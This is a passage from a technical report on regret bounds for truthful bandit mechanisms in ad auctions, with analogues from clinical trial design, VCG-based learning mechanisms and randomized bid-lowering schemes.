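The same distinction explains an apparent conflict in the literature on ordinary bandits. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) study Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess about the arms from its current beliefs and plays the arm that looks best under that guess. They prove that its average regret is at most 14√(kT) for any prior, and that for some prior every algorithm has average regret of at least √(kT)/20. Lai's rate of log² T is much lower, but it applies when the prior stays fixed as T grows, whereas the prior in Bubeck and Liu's lower bound can differ for each T.

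### The same tradeoff in clinical trials

Statisticians met this problem decades earlier when deciding how many patients to enroll in a trial. In the model of Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, N patients have a disease and there are two possible treatments. Doctors give each treatment to n patients, then give the remaining N − 2n patients whichever did better. If the treatments differ by g, the expected loss is proportional to

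g [n + (N − 2n) · Pr(the trial picks the worse treatment)].

This is the regret of explore-then-commit, with N in place of T and 2n in place of M. Garivier and colleagues derive the same expression for their website test.

Colton first considers minimizing the largest possible loss. For a trial of fixed size, this has no solution unless g has an upper limit, because the loss to patients in the trial grows without bound as g does. With a fixed limit, the familiar calculation gives a trial of order N^{2/3}. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) proves that this rate is the best possible for explore-then-commit under a wide range of outcome measures. It also shows that worst-case regret grows in proportion to N if the length of the trial can't depend on N.

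Colton then puts a prior on g, normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀. If individual responses have standard deviation σ, the best share of patients to put on each treatment is

n/N = 1/(3 + √(9 + 4R)), where R = Nσ₀²/(2σ²).

For large N, this gives a total trial size of about √2(σ/σ₀)√N. If σ₀ = σ, the best trial puts about 9 patients on each treatment when N = 200 and about 99 when N = 20,000, so it grows only about 11-fold when the population grows 100-fold.

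Colton also evaluates the simple rule of always enrolling a third of the patients in the trial. He measures its net gain, which counts each later patient who gets the better treatment as a gain and each who gets the worse one as a loss. The rule always achieves at least two thirds of the highest possible net gain. But the average loss from the trial is proportional to N, so the rule does poorly in large populations when judged by regret.

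In *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, Cheng, Su and Berry (2003) later found that the first stage of the best two-stage trial is also of order √N when treatments either succeed or fail, so the square root does not depend on normally distributed responses. A small first stage is less risky when a later stage can correct its mistakes, and in their numerical results for three-stage trials in which one treatment's success rate is known, the best first stage grows only as the cube root of N.

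Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, extend the two-stage result to many other kinds of outcome and ways of valuing them. If p_1 and p_2 are the unknown success rates and the aim is to cure as many patients as possible, the best number to put on treatment 1 is, for large N, about

n_1 = √( N ∫ p(1 − p) π(p, p) dp / (2(E[max(p_1, p_2)] − E[p_1])) ),

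where π(p, p) is the prior density at equal success rates. The numerator is larger when ties are more likely. The denominator is twice the average cost of giving a trial patient treatment 1 instead of the better treatment. These are the same two quantities, f(0) and E|g|, that determined the best M for the auction.

In one example, the standard treatment works half the time and the new treatment's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a population of N, the formula then gives exactly √N patients. When N is 100, this is 10, and the true optimum is 9.

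A larger example concerns a vaccine for Navajo children, with an estimated 108,000 births over 20 years. The best trial gives the vaccine to 3,162 children and a placebo to 1,585, and the expected number of cases is 416.9. The approximate formula recommends 3,524 and 2,089 children, which makes the trial about 18% larger but raises the expected number of cases only to 417.4. The exact size of the trial therefore matters little near the optimum.

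The 2018 review *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* also concludes that the best trial size grows as √N for a wide range of outcomes and objectives. The rule can fail in small populations if a trial has a fixed cost. In an example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, setting up a trial costs $1 million, and for populations below about 3,000 the best decision is to approve the treatment without a trial.

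Doctors can end a trial once the results are clear, which the seller in a truthful auction cannot do. Colton examines a trial that treats patients in pairs and stops when one treatment is far enough ahead. This design has a worst-case optimum even without an upper limit on g. The most damaging difference between treatments is of order 1/√N, so the largest expected loss is of order √N instead of N^{2/3}.

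### Logarithmic regret with a tolerated gap

Another response to the lower bound is to stop counting small losses. In *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, Padmanabhan and colleagues let the seller choose a tolerance, Δ, and define Δ-regret as the loss from rounds in which the ad shown is worse than the best ad by at least Δ.

Their mechanism, Δ-UCB, is a form of explore-then-commit. When the maximum value is 1, it shows the ads in rotation for 8k log T/Δ² free rounds. It then adds a margin of error to each estimated CTR, multiplies the sum by the bid, and gives every remaining round to the agent with the highest score. Prices follow the same rule as in the round-robin mechanism, and bidding honestly is optimal for the same reason.

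After that much exploration, the mechanism is very unlikely to choose an ad that is worse by Δ or more, so almost all of the Δ-regret comes from exploration. The Δ-regret is at most 8k log T/Δ² + 1, which is logarithmic in T for a fixed Δ. The same rate holds for pages with several slots.

The result is compatible with the T^{2/3} lower bound because ordinary regret can be much larger than Δ-regret. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and there are two agents and a million rounds. Agent 1 values a click at 1 and has a CTR of 20%, while agent 2 values a click at 1/2 and has a CTR of 43%. Their ads are worth 0.200 and 0.215 per showing, so ad 2 is better. The mechanism explores for about 22,100 rounds, after which its margin of error is 0.05. If the estimates are accurate, the scores are

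(0.20 + 0.05) × 1 = 0.250 and (0.43 + 0.05) × 1/2 = 0.240.

Agent 1 wins, and sampling error changes this outcome only about 1% of the time. The mechanism loses 0.015 in nearly every remaining round, so its ordinary regret is about 14,600, but its Δ-regret is zero. Over a billion rounds, it would lose about 15 million, well above T^{2/3}, which is one million.

The margin causes this mistake because it adds more to the score of the agent with the higher bid. With a fixed Δ, the margin is always Δ/2 after exploration, so the bias does not shrink as T grows and worst-case regret is proportional to T. Ranking the agents by bid times estimated CTR would remove the bias, but the mechanism would still explore for only order log T rounds, so it could lose order T/√(log T) when the ads are close.

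Padmanabhan and colleagues defend the tolerance by arguing that the gap between ads rarely depends on T in practice. If the seller knows that every gap is at least Δ, then Δ-regret equals ordinary regret, so Δ-UCB has logarithmic regret. The δ-gap bound applies only to rules whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than T, so it does not contradict this result. Δ-UCB's guarantee in such auctions, of order k log T/Δ², is still worse than UCB1's, which is of order k log T/Δ and does not require knowing Δ.

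If the gap is 1/T, showing the wrong ad in all T rounds gives a total regret of at most 1, so they are also mistaken in arguing that such a gap would give even an ordinary UCB algorithm linear regret. The gaps that determine the lower bound are much larger, about T^{−1/3}, and showing the wrong ad throughout then gives regret of about T^{2/3}.

A seller who doesn't know the smallest gap could reduce Δ as T grows. The tolerated loss can be nearly ΔT, so to keep it to order T^{2/3} she would have to set Δ at about T^{−1/3}. The mechanism would then explore for order kT^{2/3} log T rounds, so its regret would again be of order T^{2/3} or higher.

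## Does the rate also hold for revenue and for prices that must be learned?

So far, regret has meant lost welfare, which does not depend on payments. A seller who cares about revenue can also lose money by showing the right ad at the wrong price. The T^{2/3} rate still holds for revenue if bidders plan over the whole auction, but not if they care only about the current round. If the aim is to charge everyone the correct price, regret is of order T^{2/3} even when all agents are honest.

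### Revenue compared with a second-price auction

Even a seller who knows every CTR cannot collect the full value of the best ad, because the values are private. Devanur and Kakade therefore compare a mechanism's revenue with that of a truthful second-price auction run with known CTRs. That auction earns the second-highest v_i μ_i each round, so revenue regret is T times this amount minus the expected total payments. In the first example of this report, the two ads were worth 10 and 9 cents per showing, so the benchmark is 9 cents a round.

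A mechanism can have revenue regret without ever showing the wrong ad. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* gives an example with two ads that both have a CTR of 0.5, where the agents value a click at 1 and 2. Suppose the seller estimates the CTRs as 0.5 and 0.8. Ad 2 wins, as it should, but its owner pays 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 per click instead of 1, so the seller earns about 0.31 per round instead of 0.5. Gatti and colleagues likewise note that welfare regret stops growing once the estimates are good enough to pick the right ads, but revenue regret can continue.

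Free exploration also loses more revenue than welfare. In the earlier close auction, both agents valued a click at 1 and the CTRs were 0.50 and 0.49. Exploring for 10,000 rounds lost only 50 in welfare, because the two ads were almost equally good, but it lost 4,900 in revenue, because the seller gave away rounds that would have earned 0.49 each.

Devanur and Kakade's upper bound uses round-robin exploration followed by commitment, with a margin of error added to each estimated CTR. Let μ̄_i be the estimate plus the margin, let w be the winner, and let S be the second-highest μ̄_i b_i. The winner pays S/μ̄_w per click, so the seller expects S μ_w/μ̄_w per round. With near certainty, every μ̄_i is at least the true CTR, so S is at least the benchmark. The shortfall per round is therefore at most

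S − S μ_w/μ̄_w = (S/μ̄_w)(μ̄_w − μ_w).

The first factor is the price per click, which never exceeds the winner's bid. The second factor is at most about twice the margin, which is of order √(k log(kT)/M) after M exploration rounds. If no bid exceeds b_max, total revenue regret is at most of order b_max [M + T√(k log(kT)/M)]. This is the same tradeoff as for welfare. The best M gives regret of order b_max k^{1/3}T^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors.

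### Why free rounds are unavoidable

For the lower bound, Devanur and Kakade first suppose that the auction charges after every round. There are two bidders, the allocation rule is scale-free, and the slot is never empty. A round is competitive if bidder 1 can win it with a high enough bid, whatever bidder 2 bids. As explained earlier, a click on ad 2 in a competitive round cannot affect whether bidder 1 wins a later round.

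The seller can therefore use clicks on ad 2 only from rounds that are not competitive for agent 1, and these rounds earn no revenue. In such a round, agent 2 has some bid that agent 1 cannot beat. Because the rule is scale-free, only the ratio of the bids matters, so agent 1 cannot beat any other bid by agent 2 either. Ad 2 therefore appears whatever the agents bid. Agent 2 pays the lowest bid with which she would have won, which is zero.

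In a competitive round, the seller in effect chooses a threshold θ, showing ad 1 if b_1/b_2 is above θ and ad 2 if it is below. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, which is θb_2 per click for agent 1 or b_1/θ for agent 2. A seller who knew the CTRs would set θ to μ_2/μ_1.

Now let δ = T^{−1/3} and consider two auctions.

| | Agent 1's value and CTR | Agent 2's value and CTR | Value of showing either ad | Best θ |
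|---|---|---|---|---|
| First auction | 1/2 + δ and 1 | 1 and 1/2 + δ | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 + δ |
| Second auction | 1/2 − δ and 1 | 1 and 1/2 − δ | 1/2 − δ | 1/2 − δ |

The two ads are equally good in each auction, so welfare regret is zero whatever the seller does. But the revenue benchmark is the full value of a showing, so the seller has revenue regret whenever the winner pays less than that value.

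If θ is at most 1/2, agent 1 wins in the first auction and pays at most 1/2, so the seller loses at least δ. If θ is above 1/2, agent 2 wins in the second auction, and the seller's expected revenue is (1/2 − δ)²/θ, which is at least δ(1 − 2δ) below 1/2 − δ. The seller therefore loses about δ or more in one of the two auctions, whatever the threshold.

To choose well, the seller must learn whether ad 2's CTR is above or below 1/2. The bids differ between the auctions, but she cannot use them because θ must not depend on them. Clicks on ad 1 don't help either, because visitors always click on it. She needs on the order of 1/δ² = T^{2/3} showings of ad 2, all in free rounds that would otherwise have earned about 1/2 each. If she has many fewer, she chooses the wrong side of 1/2 with constant probability and again loses order δT = T^{2/3}.

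With a million rounds, the two possible CTRs are 0.51 and 0.49. Showing ad 2 for free 2,500 times loses about 1,250 in revenue. The estimated CTR then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the wrong side of 1/2 about 16% of the time. These errors add an expected loss of at least about 1,600 over the remaining rounds.

Devanur and Kakade's short proof for immediate payments uses a slightly different pair of auctions, in which the ads are not tied. It mistakenly measures the loss against the better ad instead of the second best. The tied auctions above come from their longer proof, which doesn't have this error.

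### One bid and payment at the end

The longer proof covers auctions that take a single bid at the start and charge after round T, so the payment rule can use every click the auction has observed, including those from competitive rounds.

In the tied auctions, revenue regret equals the total amount the agents keep. By the payment formula, agent 1 keeps the integral of her clicks over all bids below her own. For this integral to be small, her ad must rarely appear when b_1/b_2 is below the true ratio of the CTRs. Likewise, ad 2 must rarely appear when b_1/b_2 is above that ratio. The allocation must therefore switch from ad 2 to ad 1 near 1/2 + δ in the first auction and near 1/2 − δ in the second.

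Suppose the ratio of agent 1's bid to agent 2's is 25% above the ratio at which the allocation should switch, and ad 2 still appears in N rounds. Since only the ratio of the bids matters, agent 2 would have received those N rounds in the original auction even if she had cut her bid by 20%. Her discount is therefore at least 20% of her bid on each click in those rounds. The seller must keep N below order T^{2/3} to keep regret below that order.

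But the seller must also calculate agent 1's payment at this higher bid. The payment depends on how many clicks agent 1 would have received at every lower bid, so it depends on the bid at which the allocation switches. The seller has too few clicks on ad 2 to tell whether its CTR is 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ. Agent 1's payment must be the same for any two click realizations with the same observed clicks at the higher bid, so the allocation must switch at about the same bid in both. That bid is wrong for one of the two auctions, and the seller again loses order δT.

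Devanur and Kakade's proof also covers auctions in which honest bidding fails to be a dominant strategy with some small constant probability over the clicks. The earlier proof that truthful mechanisms must separate exploration from the use of bids relied on very unlikely click realizations, in which clicks stop after some round. That left open whether a seller could lower her regret by ignoring those realizations. In Devanur and Kakade's proof, the realizations that cause high regret have constant probability, so they still matter after she excludes a small enough fraction of cases. Revenue regret must be measured over the cases in which the auction is truthful, because otherwise the seller could make up her losses with enormous charges in the others.

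The lower bound also holds for a random choice among always-truthful auctions. The proof covers only two bidders, scale-free rules and a slot that is always filled. Devanur and Kakade say it is unclear whether scale-freeness is necessary, and they conjecture that the k^{1/3} in their upper bound is unavoidable.

### Bidders who care only about the current round

The lower bound requires bidders who consider how a bid affects later prices. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* studies myopic bidders, who maximize their gain in each round and ignore the future. With such bidders, the seller can run a second-price auction in every round, using upper confidence bounds in place of the CTRs, and update the bounds after each click. The bounds are fixed before the round's bids arrive, so a myopic bidder has no reason to lie.

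Revenue regret is now of order √T up to logarithms, even if an adversary chooses new values for every round. This regret comes partly from showing the wrong ad, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and partly from showing the right ad at too low a price. Unlike in explore-then-commit, every showing improves the next price. After n showings of an ad, the error in its estimated CTR is of order 1/√n, and adding these errors over all rounds gives order √T.

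The constants in the bound can be large because it divides by each ad's CTR. For two ads with CTRs of 5% and 3%, the bound guarantees positive revenue only after about a million rounds.

No mechanism can improve on the √T rate in the worst case. The proof uses four ads, each worth 1 per click. Two have a CTR of 1/2 and the other two have a CTR about 1/(16√T) higher, but the seller doesn't know which pair is better. Since the two best ads are equal, the benchmark is their full value, and showing an ad from the worse pair always loses revenue. The clicks in T rounds are too few to identify the better pair reliably, so regret is at least √T/64 in one of the two cases. This argument needs only that bidders never pay more than their bids on average and never bid above their values.

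When values are fixed and the best ad is worth a constant g more per showing than the second best, revenue regret is negative and its magnitude grows in proportion to T. The seller therefore earns more than she would if she knew the CTRs, and the paper proves that for large T the difference is at least 0.05gT.

This happens because UCB rarely shows the second-best ad, so the margin of error on its CTR stays wide. The runner-up's score includes this margin, and the winner's price depends on that score. Suppose both agents value a click at 1 and the CTRs are 0.5 and 0.4. After a million rounds, ad 2 has appeared only about 1,900 times. Its upper confidence bound is still about 0.5, because UCB stops showing it as soon as its score falls slightly below ad 1's. Agent 1 therefore pays almost her full value per click, and the seller earns nearly 0.5 per round instead of 0.4.

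A bidder who looked ahead would not accept this. If agent 1 bid 0.85 throughout, UCB would show ad 2 about 25,000 times before its score fell below hers. She would still win more than 97% of the rounds but pay only about 0.85 per click. Her total gain would be about 73,000, whereas she would gain very little by bidding honestly. The √T rate for revenue depends heavily on the assumption that bidders are myopic.

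### Bidders who look ahead

The same paper proposes an auction for bidders who care about all T rounds, again with fixed values and a constant gap between the best ad and the rest. The seller shows the ads in rotation for free until one ad's value per click times the lower confidence bound on its CTR exceeds every other ad's value per click times the upper confidence bound on that ad's CTR. She then freezes the estimates and runs second-price auctions using the winner's lower bound and the other ads' upper bounds.

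Exploration takes only order log T rounds, and revenue regret is again negative and proportional to T. In the example with CTRs of 0.5 and 0.4, the seller would stop after about 8,300 showings of each ad, when both margins are about 0.05. The winner and runner-up then both have scores of about 0.45, so the winner again pays nearly her full value.

However, this stopping rule uses the agents' values. The paper assumes that the seller can learn them truthfully before the auction, which avoids the main difficulty. If the seller had to rely on bids, agent 1 could bid 0.85 to make the gap between the agents look smaller. The free phase would then grow from about 17,000 rounds to about 227,000, and agent 1 would pay about 0.85 per click afterwards. The paper suggests fixing the length of exploration in advance instead, which removes this incentive but requires the seller to know roughly how large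 the gap is.

The paper contrasts its negative regret with the T^{2/3} rate for values chosen by an adversary, but the important difference is the constant gap. Devanur and Kakade's lower bound already holds for values that never change, and their hard auctions have tied ads.

Real advertisers probably fall between the two extremes. One way to model them is to let each bidder discount future gains by a factor between 0 and 1. The paper leaves open whether a mechanism can achieve revenue regret below order T^{2/3} for such bidders when an adversary chooses the values.

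### Three kinds of regret

Kandasamy and colleagues study agents who must learn their own values by experience. In one example, a cloud provider offers customers different levels of service. A customer finds out what a level is worth only by using it, and her experience varies with traffic and machine failures. After each round she reports how much she benefited, and she may lie.

The benchmark is the VCG mechanism run with known values. Let V(ω) be the total value of outcome ω to the agents and the seller, and let V_{−i}(ω) be the same total without agent i. VCG chooses the outcome ω* that maximizes V and charges agent i

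p_i = max_ω V_{−i}(ω) − V_{−i}(ω*).

This is how much better off everyone else would be if agent i were absent. With a single slot, it equals the second price. In the example with CTRs of 0.5 and 0.4, agent 2 would get the slot if agent 1 were absent, and it would be worth 0.4 per round to agent 2, so agent 1 pays 0.4 per round on average.

Kandasamy and colleagues define three regrets relative to this benchmark. Welfare regret, R_w, is the total value lost by choosing worse outcomes. The agents' regret, R_a, is the shortfall in their combined utility, and the seller's regret, R_0, is the shortfall in the seller's utility. Payments only move money between the agents and the seller, so R_w = R_a + R_0.

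A seller can make her own regret small by overcharging, so a bound on R_0 alone is little evidence that prices are right. In the example, the UCB auction for myopic bidders has a welfare regret of about 200 over a million rounds, but a seller's regret of nearly −100,000 and an agents' regret of nearly 100,000. To rule out such results, Kandasamy and colleagues define VCG regret as the largest of kR_w, R_a and R_0, where k is the number of agents.

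### Why honest agents do not remove the problem

To charge agent 1 the right price in this example, the seller has to know ad 2's CTR accurately, but each showing of ad 2 loses 0.1 in welfare. After N showings, the typical error in its estimated CTR is about 0.5/√N, so the error in the winner's total payment is about 0.5T/√N. If the estimate is too high, agent 1 loses money, and if it is too low, the seller does. Balancing N against T/√N again gives T^{2/3}, even though nobody lies and the seller may use every click she observes.

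An ordinary bandit algorithm can stop testing ad 2 once it is clear that the ad is worse. The seller has to keep testing it even after she knows she should not show it, because its exact value determines what someone else should pay.

Kandasamy and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. For k ≥ 2 agents and T ≥ 128k, every mechanism has an expected VCG regret of at least

(1/50)(k − 1)^{4/3}T^{2/3}

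on some problem, even if every agent reports honestly. With a million rounds, this is 200 for two agents and about 4,300 for eleven. Some of the growth with k comes from the definition, which multiplies welfare regret by k and adds up the regrets of all the agents.

The proof compares two problems with the same best outcome but different prices. Outcome 0 is worth 1/2 to every agent. For each agent j, there is also an outcome j that is worth nothing to her. Outcome j is worth 1/2 to every other agent in the first problem and 1/2 + δ in the second. The seller gets no direct value from any outcome. If δ is small enough, outcome 0 is clearly best in both problems.

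In the first problem, agent j should pay nothing, because the others would be no better off without her. In the second, the others would switch to outcome j without her and gain δ each, so she should pay (k − 1)δ. The seller can tell the two problems apart only by choosing one of the outcomes 1 to k, and in the first problem each such choice loses 1/2 in welfare.

With two agents and a million rounds, the proof sets δ at about 0.025. A seller who never ran a test might charge each agent δ/2 per round. She would overcharge the agents by a total of about 25,000 in the first problem and undercharge them by the same amount in the second.

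Each test gives k − 1 noisy reports, so after N tests the seller can't reliably detect a δ smaller than about 1/√(kN). An undetected difference of this size changes the k agents' total payments by about k^{3/2}/√N per round. The tests add order kN to the scaled welfare regret. The two losses balance when N is of order k^{1/3}T^{2/3}, and both are then of order k^{4/3}T^{2/3}.

This lower bound has a different cause from Babaioff and colleagues' bound for welfare and Devanur and Kakade's bound for revenue. Those bounds arise because a truthful mechanism may need clicks that it did not observe, and they disappear if agents are sure to be honest. This one holds even if agents are honest, but it applies only to the largest of the three regrets. It doesn't rule out a mechanism with welfare regret of order √T if the seller accepts errors in the prices.

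### VCG-Learn

Kandasamy and colleagues' mechanism, VCG-Learn, repeatedly returns to exploration. Let L be the number of rounds needed to give every agent every possible allocation at least once. Stage q begins with L free rounds that cover these allocations, followed by about (5/6)L√q rounds in which the seller uses her estimates to choose outcomes and set prices. With L = 10, each stage has 10 free rounds, while the number of priced rounds grows from about 8 in the first stage to about 83 in the hundredth.

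After Q stages, the seller has explored for LQ rounds, while the total number of rounds grows as LQ^{3/2}. Exploration therefore takes up order L^{1/3}T^{2/3} of the first T rounds. With L = 10 and T = 1,000,000, about 31,000 rounds are free. The seller does not need to know T in advance.

The seller chooses whether to estimate values from the exploration rounds only or from all rounds, and whether to set prices that favor herself or the agents. To favor herself, she uses upper confidence bounds for what the other agents would have gained without agent i and lower bounds for what they gain with agent i present. To favor the agents, she swaps the bounds, which can make prices negative.

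The table gives the rates when prices favor the agents, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of allocations an agent can receive, and W is the largest possible welfare in a round.

| | Estimates from exploration rounds only | Estimates from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most an agent can gain by lying | L^{1/3}T^{2/3} | kL^{1/3}T^{2/3}, if the others are honest |
| Most an honest agent can lose by taking part | L^{1/3}T^{2/3} | √(mT) |
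| Welfare regret | kL^{1/3}T^{2/3} | k√(mT) + WL^{1/3}T^{2/3} |
| VCG regret | k²L^{1/3}T^{2/3} | k²L^{1/3}T^{2/3} |

VCG regret matches the lower bound's dependence on T, but the two bounds differ in how they grow with k.

VCG-Learn is only approximately truthful because honest reports are noisy. Under VCG prices, an agent does best when the mechanism uses her true average value, but honest reports of her experiences give it an estimate that may be too high or too low. A lie could correct this error, but at best it would lead the mechanism to use her exact value. So when the seller uses only exploration data, an agent can gain no more by lying than she loses from the error. An agent who already knows her values can submit them at the start, and then honesty is exactly optimal.

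If the seller uses data from all rounds, an agent's reports can also affect what the mechanism later learns about other agents. The guarantee is then weaker and holds only if the other agents' reports follow a fixed pattern, as honest reports do.

In both cases, the average gain from lying falls to zero as T^{−1/3}, but the proven bound is loose. Suppose there is one slot and two agents whose rewards are between 0 and 1. Under the bound with exploration data only, an agent could still gain up to 0.24 per round over a million rounds and 0.03 over a billion. Kandasamy and colleagues argue that people will be honest if the benefit of lying is negligible, but their bound guarantees a negligible benefit only in very long auctions.

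The paper also simulates ten agents who all report truthfully and compete for one item over 3,000 rounds. Using all the data gave lower regret than using only exploration data. Agents with low values did better than under VCG with known values, where they would get nothing, because they received the item for free during exploration.

### Markets that change over time

Prices are also hard to learn when today's allocation affects tomorrow's opportunities. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) divide time into episodes of H steps. The seller's choice at each step influences the market's next state, and the market returns to its starting state after each episode.

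To price agent i's participation, the seller needs to know the best policy for a market without agent i. The seller never uses that policy while agent i is present, and a standard learning algorithm would gather little information about it. Lyu and colleagues solve this with an initial phase that ignores rewards and visits the parts of the market the seller knows least about, which yields data good enough to evaluate any policy.

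Their regret over T episodes is of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, for welfare, for the agents and for the seller. They prove a lower bound on the largest of the three, scaled as in VCG regret, with main term k^{4/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}. If the seller keeps learning after the initial phase, part of their bound on welfare regret falls to order √T, and so does part of their bound on each agent's regret when prices favor the agents, but exploration still adds regret of order T^{2/3}.

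*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a market that never resets. After each change of policy, the seller must wait for the market to settle before judging the results. A dishonest bidder can also steer the market into a bad state, and recovery may take many rounds. If the market can move from any state to any other in a single step, as the paper assumes, average regret falls with high probability to a level the seller can make as small as she likes. This guarantee is weaker than the T^{2/3} rate.

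### Agents who can only compare options

Many people would find it hard to put a number on their experience. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, they report only which of two allocations they prefer. The paper's main example is an electricity grid operator that pays households to shift their use of heating or appliances. A household may not know how much money would make up for a colder room, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

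The paper assumes that agents choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they choose the better option more often when the difference is larger. If option A costs an agent x less than option B, she chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^{−x}). Her cost is a weighted sum of d known features of the allocation, and the planner has to learn the weights.

There may be infinitely many allocations, so the planner cannot try them all as VCG-Learn does. She instead selects the comparisons that are most informative about the weights. She needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs and can ask about each repeatedly. After Q questions per agent, the error in the estimated cost differences is of order d/√Q, up to logarithmic factors. In a one-time allocation, this error also limits what an agent can gain by lying and what an honest agent can lose by taking part.

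For repeated allocations, the paper uses the same schedule as VCG-Learn. It proves upper bounds of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, on the gain from lying, the possible loss to an honest agent and welfare regret. Comparisons therefore give bounds with the same dependence on T as numerical reports. The paper proves no lower bounds and does not bound the planner's own regret. Her costs could be substantial, because for each comparison during exploration she pays every agent twice the highest possible cost of an allocation, so that nobody loses by answering.

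In a simulation of an electricity market, the planner asked each household 1,000 questions. Under a rule that paid households their estimated costs, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22. Under VCG payments, the largest gain from the same lie was 0.01, and none of the lies tested gained more than 0.03.

These results also require the planner to know how consistently people choose. The planner can't tell from comparisons alone whether a household has small costs or has large costs and answers more randomly. If households respond only half as strongly to cost differences as the model assumes, the planner will estimate their costs at half the true amount, and asking more questions will not correct the error.

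## Which weaker forms of truthfulness bring regret back to √T?

The T^{2/3} lower bound applies when honest bidding must be best for every click realization and every outcome of any coin flips the mechanism makes. If honesty only has to be best on average over the coin flips, regret can fall to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The known mechanisms that achieve this occasionally require the seller to pay an agent a very large sum.

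### What the definition averages over

When an agent decides what to bid, she may not know the mechanism's random choices, which visitors will click, or the CTRs. Each weaker form of truthfulness requires truthful bidding to be optimal only on average over one more of these unknowns.

| Average over | Honesty is optimal for | Lower bound on regret that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every click realization and every coin flip | T^{2/3}, under the earlier conditions |
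| Coin flips | Every click realization | √T |
| Coin flips and clicks | Every set of CTRs | √T |
| Coin flips, clicks and CTRs | The seller's prior | √T on average, for some priors |

The √T bounds below the first row are the same as those for ordinary bandit algorithms, so truthfulness adds nothing to the known lower bounds there. The bound of order δT^{2/3} for easy auctions also applies only to the first row. Coin flips help only if the definition of truthfulness averages over them, because a random choice among exploration-separated rules still has regret of order T^{2/3}.

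Averaging over clicks as well does not improve the rate, but it allows simpler allocation rules. It also requires agents to accept more assumptions. The seller controls the coins and can announce their probabilities, but an average over clicks is meaningful only if clicks are independent and CTRs stay fixed. With a prior, agents must also share the seller's beliefs about the CTRs.

Devanur and Kakade's revenue bound still holds if truthfulness fails with some small probability over the clicks. Requiring truthfulness only on average is different, because an average can include a rare event with a very large payment, and the mechanism below relies on such events.

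Another option is to require honesty only within each auction. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) proves this property for a second-price auction with randomly drawn quality scores, but the property fails for bidders who consider how their current bid affects later scores.

### Lowering a bid at random

An agent's correct payment depends on how many clicks she would have received at every lower bid. If the seller could rerun the auction, the seller could estimate the payment by picking one lower bid at random and counting the clicks, a method that Archer and colleagues introduced in 2004. But each visitor arrives only once, so a bandit mechanism can run its allocation rule only once. Babaioff and colleagues solved this problem in 2010 by occasionally using the random lower bid in the real auction.

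1. Collect a bid b_i from each agent and choose a small probability η.
2. For each agent independently, keep her bid with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace her bid with b_i U^{1/(1−η)}.
3. Run the allocation rule once, using the modified bids.
4. If the mechanism kept agent i's bid, charge her b_i for each click. If it lowered her bid, pay her (1/η − 1)b_i for each click.

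In effect, the last step charges each agent her original bid per click and gives her a rebate of b_i/η per click if the mechanism lowered her bid. The average rebate has to equal the integral in the payment formula.

The unusual exponent ensures that it does. Suppose that, instead of using U^{1/(1−η)}, the mechanism draws a bid u uniformly between 0 and b_i and then treats u as if the agent had submitted it. It keeps u with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws again between 0 and u, continuing until it keeps a bid. This procedure gives the same distribution of modified bids as step 2. Let C̃_i(u) be the average number of clicks agent i would get by submitting u, including the effect of any random lowering. Given a first draw of u, her average number of clicks is exactly C̃_i(u). The average rebate is therefore

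η · (1/b_i) ∫₀^{b_i} (b_i/η) C̃_i(u) du = ∫₀^{b_i} C̃_i(u) du.

The payments must match the allocation rule the mechanism uses, and lowering bids changes that rule. A single uniform draw would not work because it would estimate the integral for the original rule.

### The unseen click again

The two-round example from earlier shows how this gets around the missing information. Agent 1 bids 2 and agent 2 bids 1. Agent 1 wins both rounds and gets two clicks. Her correct payment is 2 if ad 2 would have been clicked in round 1 and 1.5 if not, but ad 2 never appeared.

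Suppose η is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the mechanism does not change agent 2's bid. With probability 0.9, it keeps agent 1's bid and charges her 4, her full value for two clicks. This charge does not depend on the unseen click. With probability 0.1, it lowers her bid and pays her 18 for each click she gets.

| Agent 1's modified bid | Probability | Her payment if ad 2 would get a click in round 1 | Her payment if it would not |
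|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (unchanged) | 0.900 | 4 | 4 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0.046 | −36 | −36 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 0.025 | 0 | −18 |
| Below 1/2 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Average payment | | 1.93 | 1.48 |

The averages differ slightly from 2 and 1.5 because lowering bids changes the allocation a little. Her payment depends on ad 2's click only when her modified bid is between 1/2 and 1. In that case ad 2 appears in round 1, so the mechanism records whether ad 2 gets a click.

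An honest agent never pays more than her bid for a click, so she never loses money, whatever the coin flips and clicks turn out to be. But honesty is optimal only on average. If agent 1 knew that the mechanism would keep her bid, she would bid just above 1 to pay less, and if she knew that it would lower her bid, she would bid as high as possible to increase the rebate.

### Which allocation rules qualify

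The reduction works only if an agent's clicks never fall as her bid rises, since otherwise no payments can make the rule truthful. Lowering bids at random preserves this property because, with the coin flips fixed, a higher bid leads to a higher modified bid. The resulting mechanism is truthful on average over its coin flips alone if the property holds for every click realization, and on average over both coin flips and clicks if the property holds only on average over clicks.

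UCB1 has the property only on average. In the earlier four-round example, agent 1 gained a click by bidding low, because her ad would get a click in round 4 but not in round 3. But when clicks are independent and CTRs are fixed, she cannot expect to gain by waiting.

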